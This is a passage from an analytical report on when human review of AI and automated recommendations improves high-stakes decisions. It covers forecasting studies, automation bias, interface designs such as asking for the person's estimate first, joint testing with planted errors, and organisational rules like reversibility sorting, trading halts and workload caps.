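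The scores don't measure how people and models handled risk. People bet cautiously when six boxes were of one colour and four of the other, and raised their bets as the odds improved. The two highest-scoring models bet about 90% of what they could, whatever the odds. That suits a game that counts only the total score, but it could ruin an investor. Suppose she makes ten bets, each with a 60% chance of doubling her stake, and wins six, the expected number. If she stakes 90% of the money she has each time, she ends up with 1.9^6 × 0.1^4 of what she started with, or about half of one percent. If she stakes 20% each time, she makes a profit of 22%.

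Forecasting tournaments are a harder test because the questions are about real events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems.

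Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this in *Not So Fast*. It added that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices the model was shown, so the model may have done little more than copy them. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but both facts come from the institute's own publications.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a fairer contest. Ten professionals and the best bots answer the same questions at the same time, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. On a scale where zero means a tie, the bots' combined forecast scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 by summer 2026, a gap that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

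In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The best people and the best machines are therefore about equal on questions of this kind. Most officials who approve risky operations are not among the best forecasters, so a comparison with them would probably favour the machines. Machines are also much faster. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

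### What the person costs

Keeping a person in the loop also takes money and time. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated 86.4 million tasks to find out when the expense is worthwhile. Each task went to a person, a machine or both, and poor work led to an extra loss.

The table uses invented numbers to apply a simplified version of the model to a hard task that people do better than machines. After paying for the work, the organisation keeps 50% of the value if a person did it, 80% if a machine did and 30% if it paid for both. It then loses 0.8 times the amount by which performance falls short of a perfect 1.

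| Who does the task | Performance | Value kept | Loss from errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Machine | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.48 | −0.16 |
| Both, performing at their average | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Both, improving on each other | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.08 | +0.19 |

Zanardelli found the same pattern in hard tasks. The combination was the best choice if person and machine improved on each other, and often the worst if they didn't. Much of this follows from his assumptions, because an average can't beat the better of two performances and he gave the combination higher costs than the machine in every simulation. All the data are synthetic, as he acknowledges, so they can't show how often real teams achieve the improvement. They do show that adding a reviewer isn't a cautious compromise unless someone has established that she improves the result.

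In war, the reviewer may do active harm. Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that people who can't keep up with a machine will find ways to clear the backlog. They may approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without looking, or change the settings without permission, for example so that the software requires approval less often. Each shortcut preserves the appearance of control, but in a tightly coupled system it can cause failures elsewhere. Hill and Gerras offer no measurements. They quote officers who used Lavender, but the officers describe only people accepting recommendations with hardly any scrutiny, not bundling them or changing the settings.

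In computer security, attackers determine how quickly defenders must act. According to an industry tracker cited by The Cipher Brief, the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it fell below a year in about 2021 and below a day in 2026. If a person takes a day to review each repair, attackers may use the flaw before it is fixed.

According to the same opinion piece, defenders of human review face a dilemma, because the machine saves little if the reviewer repeats its work, and it is unclear what she adds if she doesn't.

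All this makes a strong case, both moral and practical, for taking people out of the decision. If a program wrongly clears five dangerous cases in every 1,000, and a person working with it wrongly clears seven, keeping the person in the decision harms two people who would otherwise have been safe. The principle that a human should decide does little to justify that harm to them.

### When conditions change

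The usual reply is that machines learn from the past and fail when the present no longer resembles it. Meehl himself gave the example of a formula that correctly gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula.

Complex risks involve many such situations, since the worst disasters rarely appear in any record. But people also judge these situations badly, because the situations lack the regular conditions and prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition requires. *Confirmation bias* cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which teams of people and AI worked on cases unlike those the AI had been trained on. The teams did no better than the AI alone in any of the three tasks.

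Progress in AI has itself tested forecasting under new conditions. Top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year. These misses may amount to one large miss rather than many separate ones, because all the forecasts depend on the same trend. Still, the record doesn't support the idea that people notice breaks with the past that machines miss.

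Seeing a machine's answer may also keep a person from noticing that it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which radiologists were right about 80% of the time until a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Their accuracy then fell to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The observer in Meehl's example can improve on the formula's prediction because she knows about the broken leg, which the formula leaves out. She doesn't need better judgement. Anyone who had looked up the Minab site on a public map would likewise have known something missing from the target database. So the argument from changed conditions justifies keeping people who have such facts, but not people who only feel that this time is different. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust later warned that experts who are free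 to make exceptions make too many.

### Errors that everyone shares

Radiologists at a hundred hospitals will miss different tumours. If the hospitals all rely on one program, they may all miss the same kind, and no hospital will get a different result that could reveal the mistake.

Shared errors also limit what anyone gains from a second opinion. If *n* judges each have a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is

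s × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

Suppose each judge is typically off by 10 points. If a hundred judges make unrelated errors, the average of their estimates is typically off by 1 point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by 5.5 points, and at 0.8 it is off by 9. The average from a hundred identical copies of one program, given the same data, is off by 10 points, the same as a single copy.

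Even different AI models may resemble each other more than people do in their attitudes to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from different companies with 100 people. Each model and person steered a drone past obstacles, judged how urgently patients needed treatment and invested money. They also rated the danger, so the researchers could measure how much risk each took at a given level of perceived danger. People ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models fell in a narrow band near the human average.

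Six models would probably cover a narrower range than 100 people even if the models varied just as much. Sun and colleagues measured attitudes to risk, which differ from errors in estimating it. If six banks used these six models, they might make similar investments, and a crash that hurt one might hurt them all. But two models with the same attitude could still misjudge different dangers.

On Metaculus in spring 2026, the top bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Averaging the bots' forecasts seems to have cancelled some of their errors, although the differences could be due to chance. Much larger teams did worse, and in summer 2026 the average of all 274 bots scored −12.08. That may be due more to the quality of the added bots than to errors they shared.

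Human errors are not independent either. Players of the beer game tended to make the same mistake, and most people underestimate exponential growth. People's judgements also stop being independent when they all defer to the same screen. Petrov's doubts mattered because he did not defer to the screen in front of him.

This reply therefore supports using a second source of judgement, which could be a person or another machine built on different data. A person has an advantage only if she learned about the danger differently from the machine.

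### Whose losses count

The distinction between prediction and judgement gives another reason to keep people involved. To decide whether to order an evacuation, for example, an official has to compare the harm of a needless evacuation with the harm of a missed disaster. If she wants the lowest expected harm, she should evacuate when

chance of disaster > harm of false alarm / (harm of false alarm + harm of missed disaster)

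Even if software estimates the chance of a disaster perfectly, someone still has to decide how much worse a missed disaster is than a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, the decision-maker should act when the chance is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, they should act when the chance is above 1%.

The studies that compare people with machines contain such choices too. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of performance researchers had measured. In the triage task, Sun and colleagues penalised underestimating a patient's need more than overestimating it. They also found that models with comparable scores on standard tests took different amounts of risk. An organisation that picks a model for its accuracy may therefore adopt an attitude to risk without choosing it.

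But someone can settle the ratio in advance, as the Queensland government did when it chose the rules for Wivenhoe, so the official need not weigh the losses again during each flood. Hill and Gerras even suggest that a machine designed to spare human life could make more compassionate choices than a hurried person assisted by a machine.

Questions of value are therefore a clearer reason for people to control a system's goals and limits than for them to approve each action. They also support human approval when a case raises a conflict of values that the people who set the rules did not foresee. The person approving the action then has to recognise the conflict, which she can't do if she sees only a recommendation and a button.

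### Someone to answer for it

People harmed by a decision want someone to explain it and to face consequences if it was careless. A program can't be punished or feel shame. Many laws and policies therefore require a human decision-maker, whether or not that person is more accurate than the program.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objected in 2019 that a person kept in the decision may serve only to absorb blame, which protects the system and its makers. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although an indicator light had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

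A later case is less clear. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone when she could have been watching the road. But Uber had given her the job of monitoring a car that almost never required her to intervene, and people do that kind of job badly.

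The legal scholar Ben Green took the objection further in 2022. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what those policies expect of them. The policies can then make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who checks it. Green proposes that before agencies use a system, they show that it is suitable and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

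Both objections show that responsibility for an outcome has to go with power over it, but neither shows that nobody should be responsible. The person who chose the software, set its limits or decided how many cases a reviewer gets per hour often had more influence over a mistake than the reviewer. If only the reviewer answers for it, the people who made those choices have little reason to make better ones.

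### When a reviewer is worth having

Whether a reviewer makes decisions safer depends on the errors she catches and the correct recommendations she wrongly refuses. Leaving aside the cost of her time, she improves the result if

errors caught × harm of each error > correct recommendations refused × harm of each refusal

The more accurate a program is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on its recommendations. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer catches half of those. If an error and a wrong refusal are equally bad, she does more harm than good by refusing more than 25 of the 950 correct recommendations, or 2.6%. If the program makes only ten errors and she still catches half, the limit falls to five of the 990 correct ones, or 0.5%.

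That changes if letting an error through is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Even with the better program, she could then refuse half of the correct recommendations and still do more good than harm. People are therefore most useful where approval is irreversible and refusal does little harm, and least useful where delay is as dangerous as error. For example, a commander's review is useful before a strike on a building, because the strike can be postponed but not undone.

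The reviewer can catch errors only if she has independent information. This also answers The Cipher Brief's dilemma, because she doesn't have to redo the machine's work if she can check it against information the machine didn't use. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some indirect support. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although such experiments may have differed in other ways.

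She also needs enough time to use the information, though perhaps less than a full review takes. An engineer at Wivenhoe can phone the dam for a gauge reading in a few minutes, while rebuilding the forecast would take her hours.

Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse, because without it the errors she catches stay in the system. Authority alone is not enough, though. People made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, and the combinations still did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. If her superiors punish every delay, she can't freely use that authority and will probably stop looking for reasons to.

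## How should a machine's assessment be shown so that people still judge for themselves?

A reviewer can have independent information, enough time and the authority to refuse, and still repeat the machine's answer because of how the screen presents it. Designers can change what she sees first, what she has to do before accepting a recommendation and how much information the machine gives her. Researchers have tested many of these choices, but seldom with a deadline, so a design that works without one may fail in an emergency.

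### Answering before the machine does

One simple change is to ask for the person's own estimate first. An engineer at Wivenhoe would type in the peak flow she expects at Moggill before the software shows its prediction. If the two are far apart, she knows that either she or the software has missed something.

In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Answering first made them more independent, but it apparently didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

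Whether that independence helps depends on who is usually right when person and machine disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that the person gives way in 60 of 100 disagreements, but in only 40 after answering first. Answering first then lowers the number of correct final answers from 54 to 46 if the machine is right in 70 of the disagreements, and raises it from 46 to 54 if the person is right in 70.

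The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's findings took no longer over the task, probably because anyone who sees the findings first still has to look at the X-ray. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, people in a hurry relied too much on the AI less often if they answered first, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw the recommendation first. Few other designs have been tested under time pressure.

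### Making people stop and think

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways to keep people from quickly accepting an AI's suggestions, which they called cognitive forcing functions. In their experiment with 199 people, some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to click to see it. The idea is that people seldom examine each suggestion, and instead form a general opinion of the machine and then follow or ignore it. An interruption is meant to give them a reason to look at the case itself.

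Participants in these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, although the latter may need the help more.

Users' dislike is a practical problem because people find ways around steps that annoy them. If an engineer had to wait 30 seconds before each of 40 recommendations in a night, she would spend 20 minutes looking at a blank panel. She might well do something else while she waits, or type any number to make the recommendation appear. A designer could reserve the forced step for the few decisions that nobody can undo.

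Buçinca and colleagues did not set a deadline, and a fixed wait works poorly when there is one. A thirty-second wait takes up a quarter of a two-minute decision, and the person may not spend it thinking. Asking her for an estimate instead uses that time for work she has to do anyway.

### Showing how sure the machine is

A bare recommendation looks the same whether the machine is nearly certain or almost guessing. If each recommendation comes with a probability, people can spend their time where errors are likely. Suppose a program makes 20 recommendations, 15 with a 95% chance of being right and five with a 60% chance. On average, the first group contains 0.75 errors and the second contains 2. Someone who checks only the second group reviews a quarter of the recommendations and covers 73% of the expected errors.

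In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (2023), Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 pictures. Participants first chose from six randomly ordered labels, then chose again after seeing the same labels with the AI's best guess at the top. About half also saw the probability the AI gave each label, as a percentage and a coloured bar.

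Participants were right 36% of the time before they saw the AI's ranking. Afterwards, those who saw the probabilities were right 57% of the time and those who saw only the ranking 52%. Most of the benefit came from the plants, which participants knew less about. The probabilities also brought people's confidence in their answers closer to their performance. They lowered the confidence of people who rated their knowledge of animals highly and raised the confidence of people who rated it low.

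The display added no measurable time, as both groups took about 10 seconds to give their second answer. But the AI's top label was right 59% of the time, so even people who saw the probabilities would have done slightly better by always copying it. This experiment had no deadline either, but a number is quick to read, so it would probably work better than a paragraph under time pressure.

A probability helps only if it matches how often the machine is right, and it can't reveal an error in the data the machine started from. A program that took the Minab school's label from the target database could have reported high confidence that the site was military. Showing the date of the newest image or reading next to the percentage would at least let the reviewer see how old the evidence is.

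### Flagging the moment or naming the action

A machine can also alert people to an important decision without recommending what to do. A hospital monitor might alert a doctor that a patient needs attention now (an attention signal) or recommend a particular drug (an action signal).

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two in a 2025 working paper on chess, a game in which computers play far better than any human. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, about 300 players from 55 countries took part, 36 of them with master titles. They played some full games without help and others in which a program intervened at critical moments, either showing the best move or only marking the moment as critical.

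Players who saw the best move played better on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed, when they had no help. Players who saw only the warning slowed down and thought. Their next move improved by less, but they also played better afterwards. Over whole games, both kinds of signal were better than no help. The warnings gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of the recommended moves, while weaker players gained less from the warnings.

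There are two plausible reasons why play got worse after a recommended move. The first is that some players stopped thinking, and one admitted to growing lazy and trusting the signals without calculating. The second is that the recommended move may have led to a position the player couldn't handle. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), another chess study, points out that an expert program's best move is best only if the program also plays the moves after it.

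The same could happen at a dam. Suppose software recommends the release plan with the lowest flood peak, which requires six precisely timed gate changes. If the engineers have a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, they have only a 53% chance of getting all six right (0.9^6). A plan with a slightly higher peak and a single gate change could be better. If the problem is laziness, the software should flag when a decision is needed and leave the choice to the engineers. It can still recommend an action if the problem is that a plan is too hard to carry out, but the action should be one they can complete.

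INSEAD Knowledge recommends action signals when speed matters more than reflection, as when a pilot has seconds to avoid a collision. This advice is sensible, but it is inferred from the effort that attention signals demand, because the chess experiment varied the kind of signal and not the time allowed. Attention signals can also lead people to assume that all is well when there is no warning, a mistake that officials described among staff at US Central Command.

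One experiment tested how to present recommended actions under time pressure. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people a headset and asked them to choose quickly among four targets in a two-floor building. An AI that was right 75% of the time suggested a target. The headset showed the suggested target either on a flat map or in its real position, visible through the walls.

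The see-through view increased over-reliance on the AI. Liu and colleagues had expected it to help, because people would not have to translate a map into the space around them and would have more attention left for checking the AI. But participants found the realistic display convincing, and it could make targets seem closer than they were. The view also helped people understand where things were, so a designer might use it to show the building and keep the AI's suggestion on the map.

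### Explanations

Many designers hope that people will catch a machine's mistakes if they see an explanation for its predictions. Language models can easily write a fluent explanation for any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 320 people, who predicted either whether an adult earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

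None of the explanations detectably changed people's accuracy, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive groups, though this difference could be due to chance.

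People who read the extremely persuasive explanations also took much longer to answer. The full delay was longer than the measured one, because timing started only after the last word had appeared, and the words came up one at a time, at about six seconds per 100 words. Nobody had a deadline, but under one, reading the explanation would leave less time to look at the evidence.

A model can write a convincing paragraph for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so fluency is little evidence that an answer is correct. An explanation is more likely to help if it includes a claim the reader can check quickly. A reader can compare "heart rate steady for six hours" with a chart in a few seconds, but "the overall picture is reassuring" contains nothing specific to check. Warnings about the AI may also help. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Bo and colleagues, in which a disclaimer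 that stayed on the screen tended to improve people's reliance on a language model. Other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

### Asking several machines

A second or third AI could show a person that the first answer is open to doubt. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AI programs, each right in exactly 70% of cases. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. They always answered once before seeing any advice, and these first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

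People gave better final answers with three advisers than with one on incomes (73.7% against 70.6%) and dates (about 68% against 64%), but there was no clear difference on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. When the five split three to two, consulting them did not improve people's answers.

Agreement among the advisers had a strong effect. The table shows what people did in the three-adviser groups when their own first answer was right and the majority of the AIs was wrong:

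| Task | Kept the right answer against all three AIs | Kept it when one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI therefore helped people keep correct answers, but it also made them less willing to accept correct advice. In the income task, people who had started with a wrong answer adopted the right one 90% of the time when all three AIs recommended it, and 46% of the time when only two did.

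Deferring to three programs that agree can be reasonable. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be right in about 93% of the cases where they all agree (0.343 / 0.370). If they are copies of one program, they will always agree and still be right only 70% of the time, but their agreement will look the same on the screen. Tsuchiya and Baba's programs had all learned from the same 500 examples, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. A screen with several programs should show whether they use different data, and if they don't, it would be more honest to show only one.

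Consulting more advisers also takes more time. Participants read each program's advice and explanation and answered a question about it before the next one appeared. They had no deadline, but a person with two minutes could hardly do this for five advisers.

### Testing the person and the machine together

To find out which of these designs will work for its own staff, an organisation has to test the staff and the machine together, including on cases the machine gets wrong, because measuring the machine's accuracy isn't enough. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes such a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They worked without AI, with a predicted chance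 of an emergency, with notes that highlighted the relevant data, or with both.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports on a study in which participants scored well if they showed high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who didn't. Compared with working without AI, they did 53 to 67% better when its predictions were most correct and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Suppose a nurse without AI rates emergencies four points higher than other cases. If she did 100% worse, she would rate both the same, and if she did 120% worse, she would rate emergencies slightly lower than the other cases.

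The program had trouble with some cases that participants handled easily on their own. Its misleading predictions led them to get these wrong too, even when the highlighted data contradicted the predictions. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the screen showed the prediction as a solid red bar, and Rayo said the bar swept everything else away. A probability on the screen can anchor people as well as inform them. In the plant and animal experiment, participants gave their own answer before they saw a probability.

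An average would have hidden the danger. Suppose the AI improves performance by 60% when it is right, but misleads people in one case in 20 and worsens their performance by 110% in those cases. The average effect is still an improvement of 51.5% (0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 110), and it stays positive until the AI misleads people in more than 35% of cases. A hospital that looked only at the average could buy a system that makes nurses miss emergencies they would have caught alone. Morey and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separately how people do when the machine performs well, moderately and badly.

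Such a test needs planted errors, because the machine makes too few mistakes on ordinary cases. If it errs in 1% of cases, a trial of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no errors. But planting too many teaches people to distrust the machine, and they become more careful than they would be at work. Testers can instead give 200 people 50 cases each, with one planted error at an unpredictable point. Each person sees a machine that is nearly always right, and the testers still get 200 reactions to a mistake. If 150 people catch it, the true detection rate is probably within about six percentage points of 75%.

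Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which some of the AI's treatment recommendations were deliberately unsafe. The researchers had an independent panel of intensive-care doctors check these recommendations, but they acknowledge that there is no agreed right way to resuscitate a patient with sepsis. An unusual recommendation could even be better than what the doctors would have done. Testers can avoid much of this problem by planting factual errors, such as another patient's blood test or a seven-year-old image.

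Joint tests are slower and more expensive than running a program on stored data. Morey and colleagues are developing software for such tests, so they have some interest in seeing the tests adopted, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that interest. For urgent work, the test should also have the same deadline as the job.

### A screen for a two-minute decision

Imagine a nurse who monitors a ward remotely and has two minutes to decide whether to send an emergency team to a patient. The hospital considers a missed emergency nine times as bad as a needless visit, so she should send the team if the chance of an emergency is above 10%. The screen could divide her time like this:

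| Time | What the screen shows | What the nurse does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45 seconds | The patient's readings over the last eight hours, with no machine assessment | Looks for changes and taps her estimate of the chance of an emergency |
| 45–60 seconds | The machine's estimate next to hers, in the same size and colour, with the time of the newest reading | Compares the two |
| 60–105 seconds | If only one estimate is above 10%, a message that the two disagree and the reading that would best settle it | Gets that reading from someone at the bedside |
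| 105–120 seconds | Two buttons, to send the team or keep watching | Decides |

Suppose a patient's heart rate has risen slowly for hours. The nurse notices and puts the chance of an emergency at 30%. The machine has missed the trend, and its estimate is 4%. If she had seen the 4% first, she might have moved on to the next patient. Instead, the screen shows her that the estimates disagree and displays a request for a fresh breathing rate, which a colleague at the bedside can count in 30 seconds. That reading is independent evidence because the machine didn't have it. If the two minutes run out, the system sends the team, because a needless visit does less harm than a missed emergency.

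The nurse gives her estimate first because that order limited over-reliance even when people were in a hurry. The machine's figure is a probability because people can read one quickly. It is no more prominent than the nurse's own because of the effect the red bar had. The message about the disagreement is an attention signal. It should also counter the stubbornness of people who answer first, since the nurse has to get new evidence before she can dismiss the machine's figure. The screen leaves out written explanations and extra advisers, which take time and have shown weaker benefits or none.

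Nobody has tested this combination, and parts that work separately may not work together. It is weakest when the nurse and the machine make the same mistake, because nothing on the screen then prompts the nurse to reconsider and both look certain. The hospital could compare it with a screen that shows the machine's estimate from the start, using the same two-minute limit and the same planted errors. Even if it did well, each alert would take two minutes of a nurse's attention, so a nurse who got more than 30 an hour could not keep up.

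## Which rules for the whole decision process leave time for human judgement?

Reviewers usually can't give themselves more time to check each case, so the organisation's rules have to provide it. A hospital, for example, decides how many alerts reach its nurses, which alerts need a person and what happens to the ones nobody gets to. Armies and insurers make the same choices for their reviewers. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

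### Sorting decisions by what people can undo

An organisation can find time for its hardest decisions by spending less time on those it can reverse. In a 2016 letter to shareholders, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, compared reversible decisions to doors that people can walk back through. He argued that people should make these decisions quickly, but think slowly and consult others before making one they cannot reverse.

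According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the US Department of Homeland Security requires human oversight when an AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights, health or safety. Staff may not arrest someone or deny a benefit based on an AI's output alone. But a recent revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of these requirements, including the prohibitions, if the exception is lawful and the reasons are recorded.

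Sorting decisions by stakes depends on someone first predicting the stakes, and the prediction can be wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike they expected to kill 30 or more civilians. Such a rule would not have protected the school in Minab, because planners who thought it was a military building would have expected few civilian deaths. Reversibility is easier to judge, because nobody can undo a missile strike, whatever the building turns out to be.

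The same sorting could help in computer security, where attackers now exploit some flaws within a day. A company can often undo a faulty patch, so it could let a program install patches on office computers immediately and have a person review them afterwards. It would still need someone to approve patches to a power station's controls beforehand.

Hardly anyone has tested sorting decisions by whether they can be reversed as a rule, so the case for it rests mainly on this kind of reasoning. Sorting also gives busy staff a reason to label a decision reversible when it isn't, so the people who sort decisions shouldn't be the ones under pressure to clear them.

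### Limits that people set beforehand

A base under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, too little time for anyone to judge each shot. People therefore make their judgements in advance. Automated air defences can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow limits set by people, according to a commentary on AI targeting in War on the Rocks, a military strategy website. For example, a commander might let a battery fire by itself only at objects above a certain speed, in one sector, while an attack is under way.

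The limits have to be right, because nobody will have time to reconsider them. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. A British inquiry found that the criteria for this class were very broad because they had to cover many different missiles. The battery's operators approved the shot, but they had little time and had trained to react quickly. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down an American Navy jet.

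Preset limits work best where the threat looks very different from everything else and other traffic stays out of the area. They are much less suitable for deciding who in a city is a militant, because no measurement like speed or height separates militants from civilians.

### Delays and trading halts

Organisations can also force a pause. American stock exchanges stop trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below its previous close:

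| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | All trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. If the index closed at 5,000 the day before, the thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The index did not go on to fall 13% on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. But its members had a stake in the system, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

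China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices fell 5% within about 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% almost immediately, and the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after four days of trading.

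Researchers call this the magnet effect. If traders expect a halt, anyone who wants to sell has a reason to sell before it starts, and those sales push prices towards the threshold. Hui Chen and colleagues showed in a mathematical model published in 2024 that a halt can make prices more volatile near the threshold and make reaching it more likely. China's second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, compared with six points between the American thresholds, so traders who returned after the first halt had a strong reason to sell quickly.

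Studies of real trading halts have had mixed results. Beni Lauterbach and Uri Ben-Zion found that halts in Tel Aviv during the 1987 crash reduced the next day's imbalance between buyers and sellers but made no difference to prices in the long run. In 1994, Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared halts in single shares on the New York Stock Exchange with similar moments when trading had continued. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher and volatility 50 to 115% higher than in the comparison cases. The exchange may have halted shares when the news was especially important, which would explain part of the difference.

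A delay before every decision of a certain kind shouldn't have a magnet effect, because nobody can avoid it by acting sooner. Some American states, for example, make gun buyers wait a few days. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) estimated from more than four decades of data that these waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%. States that adopt them may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a pause can prevent some irreversible acts even if nobody reviews the decision during it.

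A fixed wait is probably better for machine assessments than a halt that starts at a threshold. If a command paused its strikes after the 500th of the day, officers might rush to get theirs into the first 500. A four-hour wait before each strike on a building would give them no reason to rush.

### A cap on volume

A delay gives no one time to think if another case arrives during it. American law has limited how many cervical smears a laboratory screener may examine since the late 1980s, after newspapers reported that overworked staff were missing cancers. A screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must have at least eight hours to do it, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide.

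Software later selected the parts of each slide that looked most suspicious. The US regulator then let a slide count as half a slide toward the daily limit if the screener looked only at those parts. This allowed a screener to examine up to 200 slides a day, at 2.4 minutes each. In 2013, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides per screener a day, after studies linked heavier workloads to missed abnormalities.

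The law set its cap as a maximum, but laboratories could treat it as a target. The half-slide rule also shows how machine assistance can loosen a cap without anyone repealing it. It was reasonable to count a partial examination as less work, but the task force's figure suggests that the regulator discounted it too much.

### Fifty reviewers and 1,000 recommendations

Suppose an organisation has 50 reviewers who each work eight hours a day, which gives it 400 hours of checking. Software makes 1,000 recommendations a day. Fifty are for irreversible actions, and each gets four hours. The other 950 get twelve minutes each. The total is

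50 × 4 + 950 × 0.2 = 200 + 190 = 390 hours.

This just fits, if nobody takes a break. A day with 3% more recommendations would already be too much.

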